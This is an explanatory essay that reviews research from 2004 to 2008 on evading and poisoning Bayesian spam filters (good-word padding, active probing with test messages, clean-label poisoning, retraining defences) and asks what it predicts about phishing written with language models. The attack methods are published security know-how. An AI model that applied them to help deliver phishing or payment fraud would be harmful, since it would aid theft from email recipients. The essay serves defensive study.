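# What the history of spam-filter evasion predicts about phishing written by language models

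## What does a spam filter do, and what counts as evading it?

A spam filter is software that sorts incoming email, delivering the mail a person wants and sending the rest to a junk folder. Since the early 2000s, many filters have used statistics to compare the words of a new message with those of old messages that people have labelled as spam or legitimate. Spammers responded by changing their wording, filter builders updated their filters, and the contest left a long research record. Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to write and interpret language. Fraudsters can now use them to produce fluent and varied email on demand. Whether the history of spam filtering is a useful guide to LLM-written phishing depends partly on what the filter builders were trying to catch.

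### Spam, phishing and payment fraud

Spamhaus, an organisation that publishes blocklists of spam senders, defines spam as email that is both unsolicited and bulk. This means the recipient never agreed to receive the message, and it is part of a larger mailing of substantively identical messages. The recipient's identity is irrelevant. Many large mail providers use a looser definition, according to the internet-industry site CircleID, and count as spam whatever their users complain about.

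A bulk spammer usually wants to sell something and has to send an enormous number of messages to do it. In *Tightening the net*, a review of filtering tools from the mid-2000s, Carpinter and Hunt give the example of a mailing to 200 million addresses with a response rate of 0.001%, which finds 2,000 buyers. If each spends $50 and the spammer keeps a quarter as commission, the mailing earns $25,000, or about a hundredth of a cent per message.

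In phishing, the sender impersonates someone trustworthy, such as a bank, to obtain passwords, money or access. A phisher can send the same fake bank notice to a million people. In spear phishing, the sender tailors the message to one recipient, so there may be only one copy. Business email compromise (BEC) is fraud in which the sender poses as a colleague, executive or supplier, usually to redirect a payment. The Better Business Bureau describes a version in which someone posing as the chief executive emails an accountant to ask for a wire transfer or gift cards. The Secret Service describes another in which criminals steal the login to a real mailbox, read the mail until they find a pending transaction, then join the conversation with new payment instructions.

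BEC also takes far more money per victim. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which counts complaints from the public, lists 24,768 BEC complaints with losses of $3.05 billion, about $123,000 each. Phishing and spoofing accounted for 191,561 complaints and $216 million in losses, about $1,100 each. The FBI files each complaint under a single crime type, so a stolen password that later led to a diverted payment may appear only as BEC. The phishing count also includes text messages and phone calls. Even so, a criminal who can hope for six figures from one email can justify spending hours on it, which a bulk spammer could not.

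### How the filter adds up evidence

Early filters looked for keywords. According to MCP Magazine's *Understanding Bayesian Analysis* (2003), this failed because words like "Viagra" occasionally appear in legitimate mail and because spammers soon learned to write "V1agra".

A naive Bayes filter replaces the hand-written list with word counts. It starts with old mail that people have sorted into spam and legitimate mail, or ham. For every word it estimates P(word|spam), the share of spam messages that contain the word, and P(word|legit), the share of legitimate messages that contain it. It then treats each word in a new message as a feature, a separate piece of evidence whose strength is the ratio of the two probabilities. If a word appears in 20% of spam and 2% of ham, finding it in a message raises the odds of spam tenfold.

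To combine the words, the filter could multiply all these ratios together. Adding their logarithms comes to the same thing and is easier to handle. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, write the score in this form:

score = log( P(spam) / P(legit) ) + Σ log( P(word|spam) / P(word|legit) )

The term before the sum reflects how much of all incoming mail is spam. Inside the sum, each word has a weight, which is positive if the word is more common in spam, negative if it is more common in ham, and close to zero if it is equally common in both. The filter blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. The method is called "naive" because it treats the words as independent of one another within each class of mail. In practice, words like "mortgage" and "refinance" tend to appear together, so the filter counts nearly the same clue twice, but it still works tolerably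 well.

*AML in Cybersecurity*, a university lecture (Vakanski, 2023), illustrates how a filter adds up word weights, using invented numbers from Daniel Lowd's teaching slides. "Cheap" has a weight of 1.0, "mortgage" has 1.5, and everything else has 0. The message "Cheap mortgage now!!!" scores 2.5, which is above the threshold of 1.0, so the filter blocks it.

With the same weights, a note from the recipient's own bank that mentions a mortgage scores 1.5, so the filter blocks it too. Blocking a legitimate message is called a false positive. Raising the threshold to 2.0 lets the bank's note through and still stops the spam offering a cheap mortgage, but a spammer who drops the word "cheap" now gets through, which is a false negative. As long as some legitimate mail scores higher than some spam, no threshold eliminates both errors.

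Builders of spam filters mostly agreed that blocking real mail (a false positive) is worse than letting spam through (a false negative), because a user can delete a stray advertisement in a second but may never discover a lost job offer. Carpinter and Hunt point out that accuracy doesn't distinguish between the two errors, since a filter that is 99% accurate could be making all its mistakes on spam or all of them on real mail. Researchers weighted a false positive as 1, 9 or 999 times as bad as a false negative, but no evidence supported any of those figures. BEC makes it doubtful that false positives are worse, because one missed message may do more harm than a year of misplaced newsletters.

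SpamBayes, a free filter that became a favourite subject for security researchers, scores words on a slightly different scale. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, give each word w a raw score that works out as:

P_S(w) = s / (s + h), where s = N_S(w) / N_S and h = N_H(w) / N_H

N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and ham messages in the training mail, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) are the numbers of each that contain the word w. The share of spam that contains w is s, and the share of ham that contains it is h. Using shares instead of raw counts corrects for having different numbers of spam and ham messages. If the training mail has 1,000 spam messages, 200 of which contain w, and 500 ham messages, 10 of which contain w, then s is 0.20, h is 0.02, and the score is 0.20 / 0.22, or about 0.91. This is the same evidence as in the naive Bayes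 sum, because 0.91 to 0.09 is the same ten-to-one ratio as 20% to 2%.

SpamBayes then pulls the scores of rare words towards a preset value, so that a word seen only once doesn't count as strong evidence of spam. It combines the scores of the most informative words into a number between 0 and 1. By default, it labels mail scoring up to 0.15 "ham", mail scoring above 0.9 "spam", and anything in between "unsure".

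### From a research paper to Graham's inbox

*A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*, by Sahami, Dumais and colleagues, described a naive Bayes filter in 1998, before the method became famous. The researchers trained the filter on 1,538 messages and tested it on 251 that had arrived later. It classified a message as junk only if it computed a probability above 99.9%, although the researchers did not take that number literally, given the method's independence assumption. Using words alone, the filter caught 94.3% of the junk and wrongly discarded 6.6% of the legitimate mail. Adding about 35 typical phrases hardly helped. The largest improvement came from adding about 20 features other than wording, such as the type of domain the sender used, the hour of arrival and whether the message had an attachment. The filter then caught 98.3% of the junk and discarded no legitimate mail, though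 the test was very small.

The idea took off four years later, when the programmer Paul Graham put his essay *A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002) online. His filter looked only at the fifteen most telling words in each message, and he reported that it missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 with no false positives. Graham told the interviewer Haskins that he had not invented Bayesian spam filtering, only a variant that worked well and was easy to build. In a follow-up talk, *Better Bayesian Filtering* (Graham, 2003), he compared his results with those of another 1998 filter, by Patrick Pantel and Dekang Lin, which caught 92% of spam with 1.16% false positives. He thought the main reason for the gap was probably that they had ignored the message headers, which record a message's sender and route. By then his own filter had produced five false positives among about 7,740 legitimate emails, a rate he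 did not trust much because the sample was small.

These figures come from Graham's own filter, running on his own mail. He argued that each user should have a filter trained on their own messages. He received a lot of mail containing "Lisp", the name of a programming language, and no spam that did, so the word worked almost like a password, and other users would have different ones. Personal filters would also slow spammers down, because they could no longer adjust a message against their own copy of a standard filter until it passed. With a million different filters, they would have to send a test mailing for every adjustment. However, training a personal filter takes a lot of labelled mail from each user. Lowd and Meek used messages labelled by Hotmail volunteers, but had too few from each user and trained one filter for everybody.

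Graham also wrote that to get past his filter, spammers would "have to make their mails indistinguishable from your ordinary mail". He expected this to limit them severely, because spam is mostly sales pitches and most people's ordinary mail is not. At best, he thought, they could send a bland sentence and a link, which few people would click.

This argument is good for bulk advertising but much weaker for phishing, which is designed to resemble ordinary mail. A fake request to pay a supplier contains the same words as a real one. An intruder who has spent a week reading the victim's mailbox also knows which words, equivalent to "Lisp", are typical of that victim's legitimate mail.

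### What an attacker can do to a filter

Learning algorithms generally rely on the assumption that future data will resemble the training data, and an adversary has every reason to violate it. In *The security of machine learning* (2010), Barreno, Nelson and colleagues classified the ways of doing this along three axes, using a taxonomy they had first sketched at Berkeley in 2006.

Attacks on a filter can be classified by the attacker's influence and by the kind of damage they do. In an exploratory attack, the attacker looks for messages that the filter misjudges, without changing the filter. In a causative attack, the attacker changes the filter by tampering with its training data. The damage is false negatives in an integrity attack and false positives in an availability attack. The table shows how these categories combine for email.

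| | Integrity: unwanted mail gets in | Availability: wanted mail gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| **Exploratory** | Pad a spam message with innocent words | Send spam under the victim's address, so that bounces and angry replies bury the inbox |
| **Causative** | Send harmless mail that reuses the words of a planned spam, so that the filter comes to treat them as innocent | Send spam full of ordinary words, so that the filter comes to treat ordinary mail as spam |

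The remaining axis is specificity. A targeted attack concerns a particular message, as when an attacker wants the filter to hide a rival's bid for a contract. An indiscriminate attack aims at a broad class of mail. Barreno and colleagues treat the axes, especially this one, as spectrums, and many real attacks would fall between the extremes.

The good-word attack is an exploratory integrity attack. In the mortgage example, the spammer can get below the threshold without changing the sales pitch by adding words whose weights total less than −1.5. Lowd and Meek call the attack passive if the spammer must guess which words will work, and active if the spammer can send test messages and see which ones get through.

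Causative attacks are usually called poisoning, and the best-known spam example is an availability attack. In the SpamBayes formula, anyone can raise N_S(w) for an innocent word by mailing the victim spam that contains it, which the victim then correctly labels as spam. The immediate result is lost legitimate mail. This still counts as evasion because, as Nelson and colleagues note, a user who keeps losing real messages will switch the filter off or start searching the junk folder, and in either case sees the spam.

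An LLM-written phishing email that gets past a filter because of its wording would also count as an exploratory integrity attack, but it doesn't quite fit the category. The spammer in the taxonomy starts with a message that the filter can recognise and disguises it, and Barreno and colleagues observe that the garbled pitch may sell less. A phisher with a language model can write something plausible from the start, and better prose may help both to get past the filter and to persuade the reader.

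It is hard to tell from crime statistics how much of this is already happening. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reported that the FBI's first figures on AI-related fraud put business email compromise (BEC) losses involving AI-generated emails and voice cloning at more than $30 million in 2025, about 1% of all BEC losses. The bureau warned that its AI figures could be too low because victims often cannot tell whether AI was used.

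Spammers sent millions of near-identical messages, had to include a sales pitch in each one, and earned almost nothing per message. Filter builders had a steady supply of freshly labelled mail and, in time, better evidence about who was sending it. Which of these conditions let filter builders cope with spam, and do those conditions hold when a language model writes the phishing?

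## How did good-word attacks work, and did retraining stop them?

The filter in the mortgage example blocked "Cheap mortgage now!!!" because the message scored 2.5, above the threshold of 1.0. Suppose the names of the recipient's town and employer, which are common in that person's legitimate mail, each have a weight of −1.0. If the spammer adds both names at the bottom of the advertisement, the score drops to 2.5 − 1.0 − 1.0 = 0.5, and the filter delivers the message. Because the filter adds up word weights, any innocent word can cancel out any suspicious one, even when a human reader would know that the innocent word has no bearing on whether the offer is genuine.

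Graham (2003) wrote in *So Far, So Good* that spammers could get past such a filter only by adding good words or using fewer bad ones. Disguising the bad words tended to backfire. His own filter gave "Viagra" a spam probability of 0.9848 and "V1agra" 0.9998, because hardly anyone except spammers used the second spelling. He thought the only trick likely to work was rewriting the pitch in innocent language, but spamming software couldn't do that, and he wrote that it "would take AI".

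Adding words was easy, and spammers did it often. *Random Acts of Spamness* (Delio, 2004) reported that gibberish was rapidly becoming common in spam, and quoted an advertisement for a sexual stimulant that contained the words "Daphnia blue-crested fish cattle". John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the free filter POPFile, studied 28 million spam messages that the security company Sophos had collected between July 2003 and April 2004. He told a conference that about 80% of them used some kind of trick (*Novelty, Trends and Questions*, Graham-Cumming, 2004). One popular trick was to hide innocent text in white letters on a white background, where the filter would read it but the recipient wouldn't.

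### Guessing, and guessing with feedback

*Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) describes two experiments from 2004 in which Graham-Cumming also attacked his own filter, POPFile. In the passive one, he added random words to a short spam message, and POPFile delivered 0.04% of the resulting messages.

In the active experiment he sent one user the same message 10,000 times, with different random words each time. Each message contained a web bug, a remote image that lets the sender detect when a mail program loads it. Whenever a message got through, he used its words to train a second filter, which a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004) called the "evil" filter. By the end he had a small set of words that could get a spam message past POPFile. Unlike a passive attacker, whose guesses never improve, he got a clue from every delivered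 message about which words to try next.

The user was Graham-Cumming himself, and the words that worked included "Berkshire" and "Marriott". Tim Peters, a SpamBayes developer, guessed in the mailing-list thread *spam classification breaker* that Graham-Cumming had been to a conference in Berkshire and stayed at the Marriott. The words had no effect on Peters's own filter. The attack took ten thousand test messages to reach one inbox, which made no sense for a bulk spammer, and Graham-Cumming called it impractical. It also fails if the mail program doesn't load remote images.

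An attacker could also learn one person's good words with less effort. Skip Montanaro pointed out in the same thread that the attacker could have taken words from Graham-Cumming's web pages and public posts instead of sending the 10,000 messages. Peters had occasionally seen spammers reply to something the target had written on a public mailing list and quote it in full, which would almost certainly include suitable words. He thought this took much more work than a mass mailing and made a poor sales pitch. Both objections are weaker for spear phishing, where one victim may be worth the effort and a plausible reply is a good way to begin a deception.

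Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, went back to passive attacks in 2004 and tried them on two filters, SpamBayes and CRM114. They trained the filters with 3,000 spam and 3,000 legitimate messages from public collections. Then they took a very short advertisement for a spyware remover, added between 10 and 400 words, and made 1,000 versions at each length. CRM114 caught every version. SpamBayes did much worse, especially when the padding came from a list of common English words instead of a dictionary:

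| Words added | Dictionary words: spam / unsure / ham | Common words: spam / unsure / ham |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 937 / 63 / 0 | 772 / 228 / 0 |
| 50 | 484 / 516 / 0 | 16 / 984 / 0 |
| 100 | 22 / 978 / 0 | 0 / 57 / 943 |
| 200 | 0 / 731 / 269 | 0 / 0 / 1,000 |

Training SpamBayes on the original advertisement helped only a little. The filter still accepted 735 of the 1,000 versions with 100 common words. Graham-Cumming later wrote that 50 common words were enough to get past SpamBayes, but with 50 words the filter labelled 984 messages "unsure" and none "ham". Whether an "unsure" message counts as getting past the filter depends on what the user does with the unsure folder.

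CRM114 probably held up because it uses patterns of several words as well as single words, and random padding creates sequences that nobody writes. Wittel and Wu suspected something similar, because adding common words made CRM114 rate the message as more likely to be spam.

SpamBayes users and developers were unconvinced by the results for their filter. Pitt (2004) objected in *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks* that the test message had almost no headers, although any real email picks up routing information on its way to the recipient. He also doubted that a public collection resembled one person's mail. According to conference notes from Apache (2004), the software foundation that hosts the SpamAssassin filter, one of the researchers explained that the spam and the legitimate mail came from different collections, and therefore from different mail servers. The filter could have used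 the headers to tell them apart, which would have made the test too easy, but removing the headers made it too hard.

Meyer (2004), in *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks*, repeated the experiment with the same bare message. When he trained SpamBayes on public mail, it accepted 781 of the 1,000 versions with 100 common words added. When he trained it on his own mail, it accepted none, however many words were added, though it labeled 495 of the 100-word versions "unsure". The message had equally few headers in both runs, so the difference must have come from the training mail. Epler (2004), in *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks*, looked up the 100 most common English words in his own SpamBayes database and found that some were strong signs of spam and few were more than weak signs of ham.

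These were small tests on a few people's mail, but they support Graham's case for personal filters. Common words are a reasonable guess at what the average person writes, but a filter trained on one inbox scores mail by what that inbox contains.

### Half a million Hotmail messages

Lowd and Meek attacked the kind of filter that a large provider might run for all its users. They trained their filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail volunteers had labelled before May 2004, and tested them on 10,000 messages that other volunteers received in the first week of May. The filters used information from the headers as well as the words, which avoids the main objection to Wittel and Wu's experiment.

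They compared naive Bayes with a maximum entropy filter, also known as logistic regression. Both give every word a weight and compare the total with a threshold, but they arrive at the weights differently. Naive Bayes calculates each weight separately from word counts. The maximum entropy filter models the odds of spam as

P(spam|message) / P(legit|message) = exp( Σ λᵢXᵢ )

where Xᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it isn't, and λᵢ is the weight of that feature. The training procedure adjusts all the weights together until they fit the labels as well as possible. This takes account of the overlap between related words, which naive Bayes ignores.

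Lowd and Meek set both filters to block 10% of legitimate mail. No user would tolerate that, but some of the apparent errors came from volunteers who had mislabelled messages or disagreed about what spam was. At this setting, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes. When Lowd and Meek briefly tried blocking 5% of legitimate mail instead, the filters were even easier to attack.

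To compare the two filters under attack, Lowd and Meek rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam message scored exactly 1 above the threshold. Adding any set of words with weights totalling −1 therefore gets half of the blocked spam through. The most negative weight was −0.13 in the naive Bayes filter and −0.63 in the maximum entropy filter, where a single feature could provide almost two-thirds of the reduction needed. The maximum entropy filter was more accurate on ordinary mail, but it also relied more heavily on a few strong features, so an attacker who found them needed fewer words.

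In the passive attacks, adding random dictionary words made matters worse for the spammer. Lowd and Meek estimated that 132 of them would push the median blocked message twice as far above the naive Bayes threshold. They attributed this to earlier spam, which by then made up most email and often contained random words. "Daphnia" hardly ever appears in ordinary correspondence, so if it is in a filter's training data at all, it probably came from spam. If 20 in 100,000 spam messages contain the word and only 1 in 100,000 legitimate messages does, its presence raises the odds that a message is spam twentyfold.

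Words that are frequent in ordinary English worked better, but the spammer needed between 845 and 2,110 of them to get half of the blocked spam through, because such words are frequent in spam as well. The most effective passive method was to pick words that are common in ordinary English but rare in spam, which a spammer can find with published word counts and a collection of spam. This in effect trains a rough copy of the filter on public data. With word counts from Reuters news articles, 112 words were enough against naive Bayes. With counts from Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups, 149 were enough against maximum entropy. However, the best source for one filter was the worst for the other, so a spammer who used Reuters words against maximum entropy would have needed 735.

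In an active attack, the attacker starts with one message that gets through and one that doesn't, and changes the first into the second a word at a time until the filter blocks it. The last two versions differ by one word and lie on either side of the filter's threshold. If adding a new word to the barely blocked message gets it delivered, that word must be good. A longer version also ranks the good words by strength, checking which can outweigh known spammy words.

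The table gives the number of added words needed to get half of the blocked spam through, with the number of test messages in brackets.

| Attack | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Best passive list | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Active, first good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Active, strongest good words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

Estimates from the word weights suggest that a spammer with feedback could beat the more accurate filter by adding nine words. That is about the length of a short sentence, and a reader would hardly notice it.

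The number of test messages worth sending depends on what the attacker can earn from the result. Lowd and Meek considered 100,000 tests reasonable for getting 10 million messages past a filter, since that is one test per hundred messages. If the filter protected only 1,000 accounts, even 10,000 tests might be too many. A shared filter is therefore a more attractive target than a personal one, although it has far more mail to learn from.

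A better choice of weights apparently could not have prevented this kind of probing, as long as the filter scored a message by adding up the weights of the words in it. Lowd and Meek proved in *Adversarial Learning* that an attacker who starts with one blocked message and one delivered message can always get spam past such a filter with at most twice the minimum number of changes. The number of tests required grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, so the attack stays feasible for large vocabularies.

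The attacker starts with the message that gets through the filter and lists every way it differs from the spam. The attacker then undoes any change that isn't needed and looks for pairs of changes that a single new change could replace. When neither step is possible any longer, the disguised spam has fewer than twice as many changes as the minimum needed to get through.

When Lowd and Meek retrained the maximum entropy filter with a stronger penalty on large weights, the attacker needed 60% to 100% more words, but the filter was still more vulnerable than naive Bayes. They expected an even stronger penalty to make the filter less accurate on mail that nobody had tampered with.

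### What happens to a good word when spammers use it

Frequent retraining was the only effective defence Lowd and Meek found. Retraining recalculates each word's score, which in SpamBayes is s / (s + h), where s is the share of spam messages containing the word and h is the share of legitimate ones. A word that appears in 10 of 1,000 spam messages and 100 of 1,000 legitimate ones has an s of 0.01 and an h of 0.10. Its score is 0.01 / 0.11, or about 0.09, which makes it an excellent good word.

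Now suppose spammers add the word to 200 new messages, and users label all of them as spam. The word has now appeared in 210 of 1,200 spam messages, so s is 0.175 and the score is 0.175 / 0.275, or about 0.64, which makes the word evidence of spam. It would have become neutral after 100 such messages, when it had appeared in 10% of both spam messages (110 of 1,100) and legitimate ones (100 of 1,000).

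Retraining has changed the word's weight in the naive Bayes sum from −2.3 to about +0.6, using natural logarithms. Every legitimate message that contains the word is now closer to the spam threshold, which is what the spammer wants in an availability attack.

To test retraining, Lowd and Meek split their 10,000 test messages in half. In one half, they added good words from a list of 1,000 to each spam message, one at a time, until the filter let it through. If 100 words weren't enough, they used the original message. They retrained the filters on this half together with the original 500,000 messages, and then attacked the other half. They duplicated the new messages to give them more weight, since 5,000 would have had little influence among 500,000.

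Before retraining, the attack using the first good words found cut the amount of spam blocked by naive Bayes by 62.5%, and the attack using the strongest words cut it by 87.2%. Either attack cut the amount blocked by the maximum entropy filter by over 99%. After retraining, only one of the four combinations of filter and attack still showed a loss, of 0.15%. In the other three, the filter blocked slightly more spam than it had before the attacks.

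That is close to a complete recovery, but the conditions were favourable to the filters. The experiment covered a single round, and the attacker used the same word lists after retraining as before. Every padded message in the training half was correctly labelled. Lowd and Meek also chose the number of duplicates that gave the best results on their test data, which probably makes the retrained filters look better than they were. The published comparison covers only blocked spam, so it does not show how much legitimate mail was wrongly blocked once its vocabulary became suspicious. Lowd and Meek called the work preliminary, and wrote that they "assume (and hope!)" that filters can retrain faster than spammers can find new words.

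Evidence from real mail is harder to interpret. Graham reported in August 2003 that his filter was still catching over 99.7% of his spam, a year after he published his method. According to the notes from Apache, the average number of tricks per spam message at Hotmail rose from 1.33 in 2003 to 1.73 in 2004. That could mean the tricks were working, or that spammers needed more because each one worked less well. In the Sophos collection, the share of spam without any tricks was also growing, and Graham-Cumming thought some spammers had realised their tricks made the messages easier to spot. This fits the retraining arithmetic, but nobody in these studies measured how much of the change retraining caused.

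### Filters that expect padding

Retraining works after an attack has started. Some researchers tried to build filters that could withstand padding they had never seen.

One approach was to stop innocent words from cancelling suspicious ones. Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, divided each message into segments and classified it as spam if at least one segment looked like spam. For the whole message to count as legitimate, every segment had to pass:

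P(legit|message) = P(legit|segment 1) × P(legit|segment 2) × …

If one segment has only a 5% chance of being legitimate, the message can't score above 5%, however innocent the rest is.

They tried several ways of dividing a message. The simplest was to cut it in half, on the assumption that spammers usually put their padding at the beginning or the end. The most successful sorted the words into spammy, neutral and innocent groups, wherever they appeared. Padding goes into the innocent group, so it doesn't affect the spammy group's score.

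Jorgensen and colleagues divided 36,674 emails, in chronological order, into eleven sets. They trained each filter on one set and tested it on the next, after adding up to 500 good words to half of the spam. They fixed precision at 0.9, so that 90% of the messages each filter flagged were spam, and measured recall, the share of all spam that the filter caught.

| Filter | Recall without padding | Recall with 500 good words |
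|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 0.984 | 0.500 |
| Logistic regression | 0.986 | 0.567 |
| Message cut in half | 0.972 | 0.673 |
| Words sorted into three groups | 0.963 | 0.927 |

Only half of the spam contained padding, so a recall of 0.5 means naive Bayes caught about as many messages as there were unpadded ones. The filter that sorted words into groups lost very little, though it was slightly less accurate than the others without an attack. A version that discarded innocent and neutral words altogether was immune to padding but performed much worse than the grouping filter, never catching more than about 76% of the spam.

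The filter that cut messages in half was easier to defeat. When Jorgensen and colleagues scattered the good words through the text instead of putting them at the end, its recall fell from 0.673 to 0.506. They also tried an attacker who knew the filter's training data and exactly which words it used, and padded every spam message with all the good words. Recall dropped to 0.743 for the filter with three groups and to below 0.06 for naive Bayes and logistic regression. They considered all the filters defeated for practical purposes, although they didn't think a real spammer could know so much.

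Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, took a different approach and treated filtering as a game between a spammer and a filter. In the simplest version, adding a word costs the spammer 1 and getting a message delivered is worth 20, so a disguise of more than 20 words isn't worth the trouble. The spammer's problem is to

minimise Σ (cost of each change), subject to Σ (reduction in score from each change) ≥ gap

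where the gap is how far the message is above the threshold. If every word costs the same, the solution is to add the most innocent words first and stop as soon as the message gets through.

A filter can take advantage of the fact that this behaviour is predictable. When a message x′ arrives, the filter considers every spam message x that a spammer following the best strategy would have turned into x′, and adds up their probabilities:

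P_A(x′|spam) = Σ P(x|spam), summed over every x for which A(x) = x′

A(x) is the message after the spammer has disguised it, or the original if no disguise was needed or worthwhile. A message now looks suspicious if it contains several of the words the filter rates most innocent and scores just below the threshold, because a spammer would have stopped disguising it once it got past the filter.

Dalvi and colleagues tested a filter that anticipates the spammer's changes, using 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. Ordinary naive Bayes missed 94 of the spam messages when they were undisguised and all 481 once the spammer added words. The new filter missed only 93 of the disguised messages and blocked no legitimate mail. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, naive Bayes missed 408 and the new filter missed 164. Synonyms therefore got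 more spam past the new filter than added words did, even though the spammer only replaced single words from a list, whereas an LLM can reword the whole message.

These results assume that the spammer and the filter's designer know all about each other's costs, and that the spammer knows every word weight. Lowd and Meek called this assumption unrealistic. The filter's success also depends on the spammer making the moves the designer expects.

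The results were less reassuring when Dalvi and colleagues had the two sides play repeatedly. The spammer added the best good words, so the retrained filter came to treat those words as signs of spam. The spammer avoided them in the next round, so the next filter treated them as innocent again, and the spammer went back to using them. This cycle repeated, and the two sides never reached an equilibrium. The filter that anticipated the spammer still did better than naive Bayes in every round.

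This cycle occurs partly because each new filter's training data leaves out old attacks. In the simulation, each new filter's word weights came from the latest round's mail. In the earlier example, if a filter deleted the 200 padded messages once spammers had moved on, the word's score would fall from 0.64 back to 0.09, and spammers could use it again. Keeping old attacks in the training data should help, but it would leave more ordinary words with raised spam scores.

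Zdziarski (2008), in *Is your spam filter really adaptive?*, complained that machine learning had degenerated into a game of cat and mouse between spammers and filter authors. He and most of his colleagues had believed that filters that learned from new mail would combat spam for them.

### What retraining needed

Retraining depended first on spammers reusing the same good words. If the 200 padded messages in the earlier example had used 20 different good words, each in only 10 messages, each word would have appeared in 20 of 1,200 spam messages. Assuming all the words started with the same counts, their scores would have risen from 0.09 to only 0.14. Jorgensen and colleagues found that training on padded spam restored most filters' performance, but warned that this would work only if later attacks contained the same good words.

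Bulk spammers had trouble avoiding repetition, partly because they couldn't control one another. Breyer (2004) gave the example of a spammer who pads a message with a passage from *Hamlet*. If other spammers have already quoted the passage, its words have acquired bad ratings, which count against the new message. A phisher who writes a separate message for each victim has less of this problem. A filter also can't heavily penalise the words of a fake invoice without blocking real invoices.

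The filter also needed users to label spam quickly. If they had reported only 40 of the 200 messages that contained the same good word, the word would have appeared in 50 of 1,040 labelled spam messages and scored about 0.32, so it would still have counted as innocent. Hotmail's volunteers were labelling tens of thousands of messages a day by 2004, according to the notes from Apache. Graham-Cumming advised updating a filter at least daily because spammers changed their tricks often. Breyer complained that some filters, including Microsoft's, were updated only every six months, which made them much easier to study and attack.

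In bulk spam, the first people to report a message protect those who receive it later. A spear phishing email may have only one recipient, in which case a report protects no one else from it. A recipient who is fooled may not report the email until money is missing. The report can still help against the next attack, but only if that attack resembles this one in some way the filter can measure.

Retraining worked better if attackers had little feedback, since otherwise they could test new words as soon as the old ones stopped working. Graham-Cumming thought it was vital to deny them feedback, and that blocking web bugs and delivery error messages would trivially defeat an active attack. That is true if the attacker can only get information from the victim's mailbox, but Wittel and Wu pointed out that a spammer with an account inside the target system could test messages there. If a large webmail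 service uses one filter for everybody, the attacker only needs to sign up. Lowd and Meek considered making the filter's answers slightly random, but an attacker could repeat each test and average the results, and legitimate users would have to put up with the extra mistakes.

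## Could spammers corrupt a filter's training, and did they?

Retraining turned good words into evidence of spam, but it also let spammers write part of the filter's training data. A spammer could therefore choose words for their effect on the filter's later decisions, whether or not the message itself got through.

Filter builders couldn't avoid the problem by retraining less often. Heckerman, one of the Microsoft researchers behind the 1998 filter, wrote with two co-authors in 2007 that filters trained on recent spam did much better than filters trained on mail even a few weeks old.

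An attacker can poison a filter's training data to let spam in, or to block legitimate mail until users switch the filter off. In the best-known experiments, from 2004 to 2008, the attacker supplied only messages, all correctly labeled. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning corrupted training data, calls this a "clean-label" attack and notes that it passes an inspection that would immediately expose a false label.

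### Diluting the evidence against spam

Graham-Cumming tried to get spam delivered by weakening every suspicious word at once. Suppose "mortgage" appears in 200 of 1,000 spam messages (20%) and 20 of 1,000 legitimate ones (2%), so the word raises the odds of spam tenfold. If 9,000 more spam messages arrive without the word, the share of spam containing it falls to 200 in 10,000, or 2%, and the word is no longer evidence either way. The extra spam also raises the term in the naive Bayes score for the overall amount of spam, but the filter adds that term only once per message, while every suspicious word in the message loses weight.

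He tested this on a naive Bayes filter that retrained itself on every message it received, using its own classifications as labels. The test mail was 10,075 of his own messages, 3,417 of them spam. He mixed in extra spam messages that each contained only one random eight-letter word. Without these, the filter caught 99.80% of the spam. With 341,700 of them, a hundred for each real spam message, it caught just under 97%.

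The attack got 101 spam messages delivered and used about 3,400 decoys for each one. It also made the filter slightly better at recognising legitimate mail, because the filter had become more lenient overall. Graham-Cumming thought a filter could easily defeat the attack by deleting rare words from its database or by not training on its own classifications.

### Making real mail look like spam

Pushing a filter in the other direction took far fewer messages. Stern, Mason and Shepherd (2004), in *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers*, used the same linguistics mailing list as Dalvi and colleagues. They added two random words to the subject line of every spam message and 100 to the body, all from a list, published for English learners, of the 1,000 most common English words. Of these 1,000 words, 982 already occurred in the collection, where they made up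 43% of the text.

They tried one filter that used every word and another that kept only the informative ones. The table shows precision (the share of blocked messages that were spam) and the approximate number of legitimate messages blocked, calculated from the precision and the amount of spam caught.

| Filter | Precision | Legitimate messages blocked (of 2,412) |
|---|---|---|
| All words, no poison | 84.7% | 87 |
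| All words, poisoned | 67.1% | 235 |
| Informative words only, no poison | 94.5% | 28 |
| Informative words only, poisoned | 84.5% | 88 |

Both filters caught 479 of the 481 spam messages before the attack and all 481 after it. The padding therefore did not help these messages get delivered. It could benefit a spammer only later, if users gave up on their filters. A slide from a SpamAssassin (2004) talk that September nevertheless called this "an attack that does work", in contrast to random padding.

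*Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (Guillion and Graham-Cumming, 2006) describes a way to do both kinds of damage with the same message. Most filters counted a word once per message, but POPFile counted every repetition. In one user's database, the word "one" was only slightly more typical of legitimate mail, with a probability of 0.536 for legitimate mail and 0.464 for spam, a ratio of about 1.15. When Guillion and Graham-Cumming added the word 1,000 times to an advertisement for cheap drugs, POPFile applied that ratio 1,000 times. This multiplied the odds that the message was legitimate by roughly 10 to the power of 62, too much for the suspicious words in the message to outweigh.

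In the databases of several long-time users, between 50% and 80% of the most common English words counted at least slightly as evidence of legitimate mail, so a spammer who picked a common word at random would usually get one that helped. POPFile users normally reported that less than 1% of spam got through.

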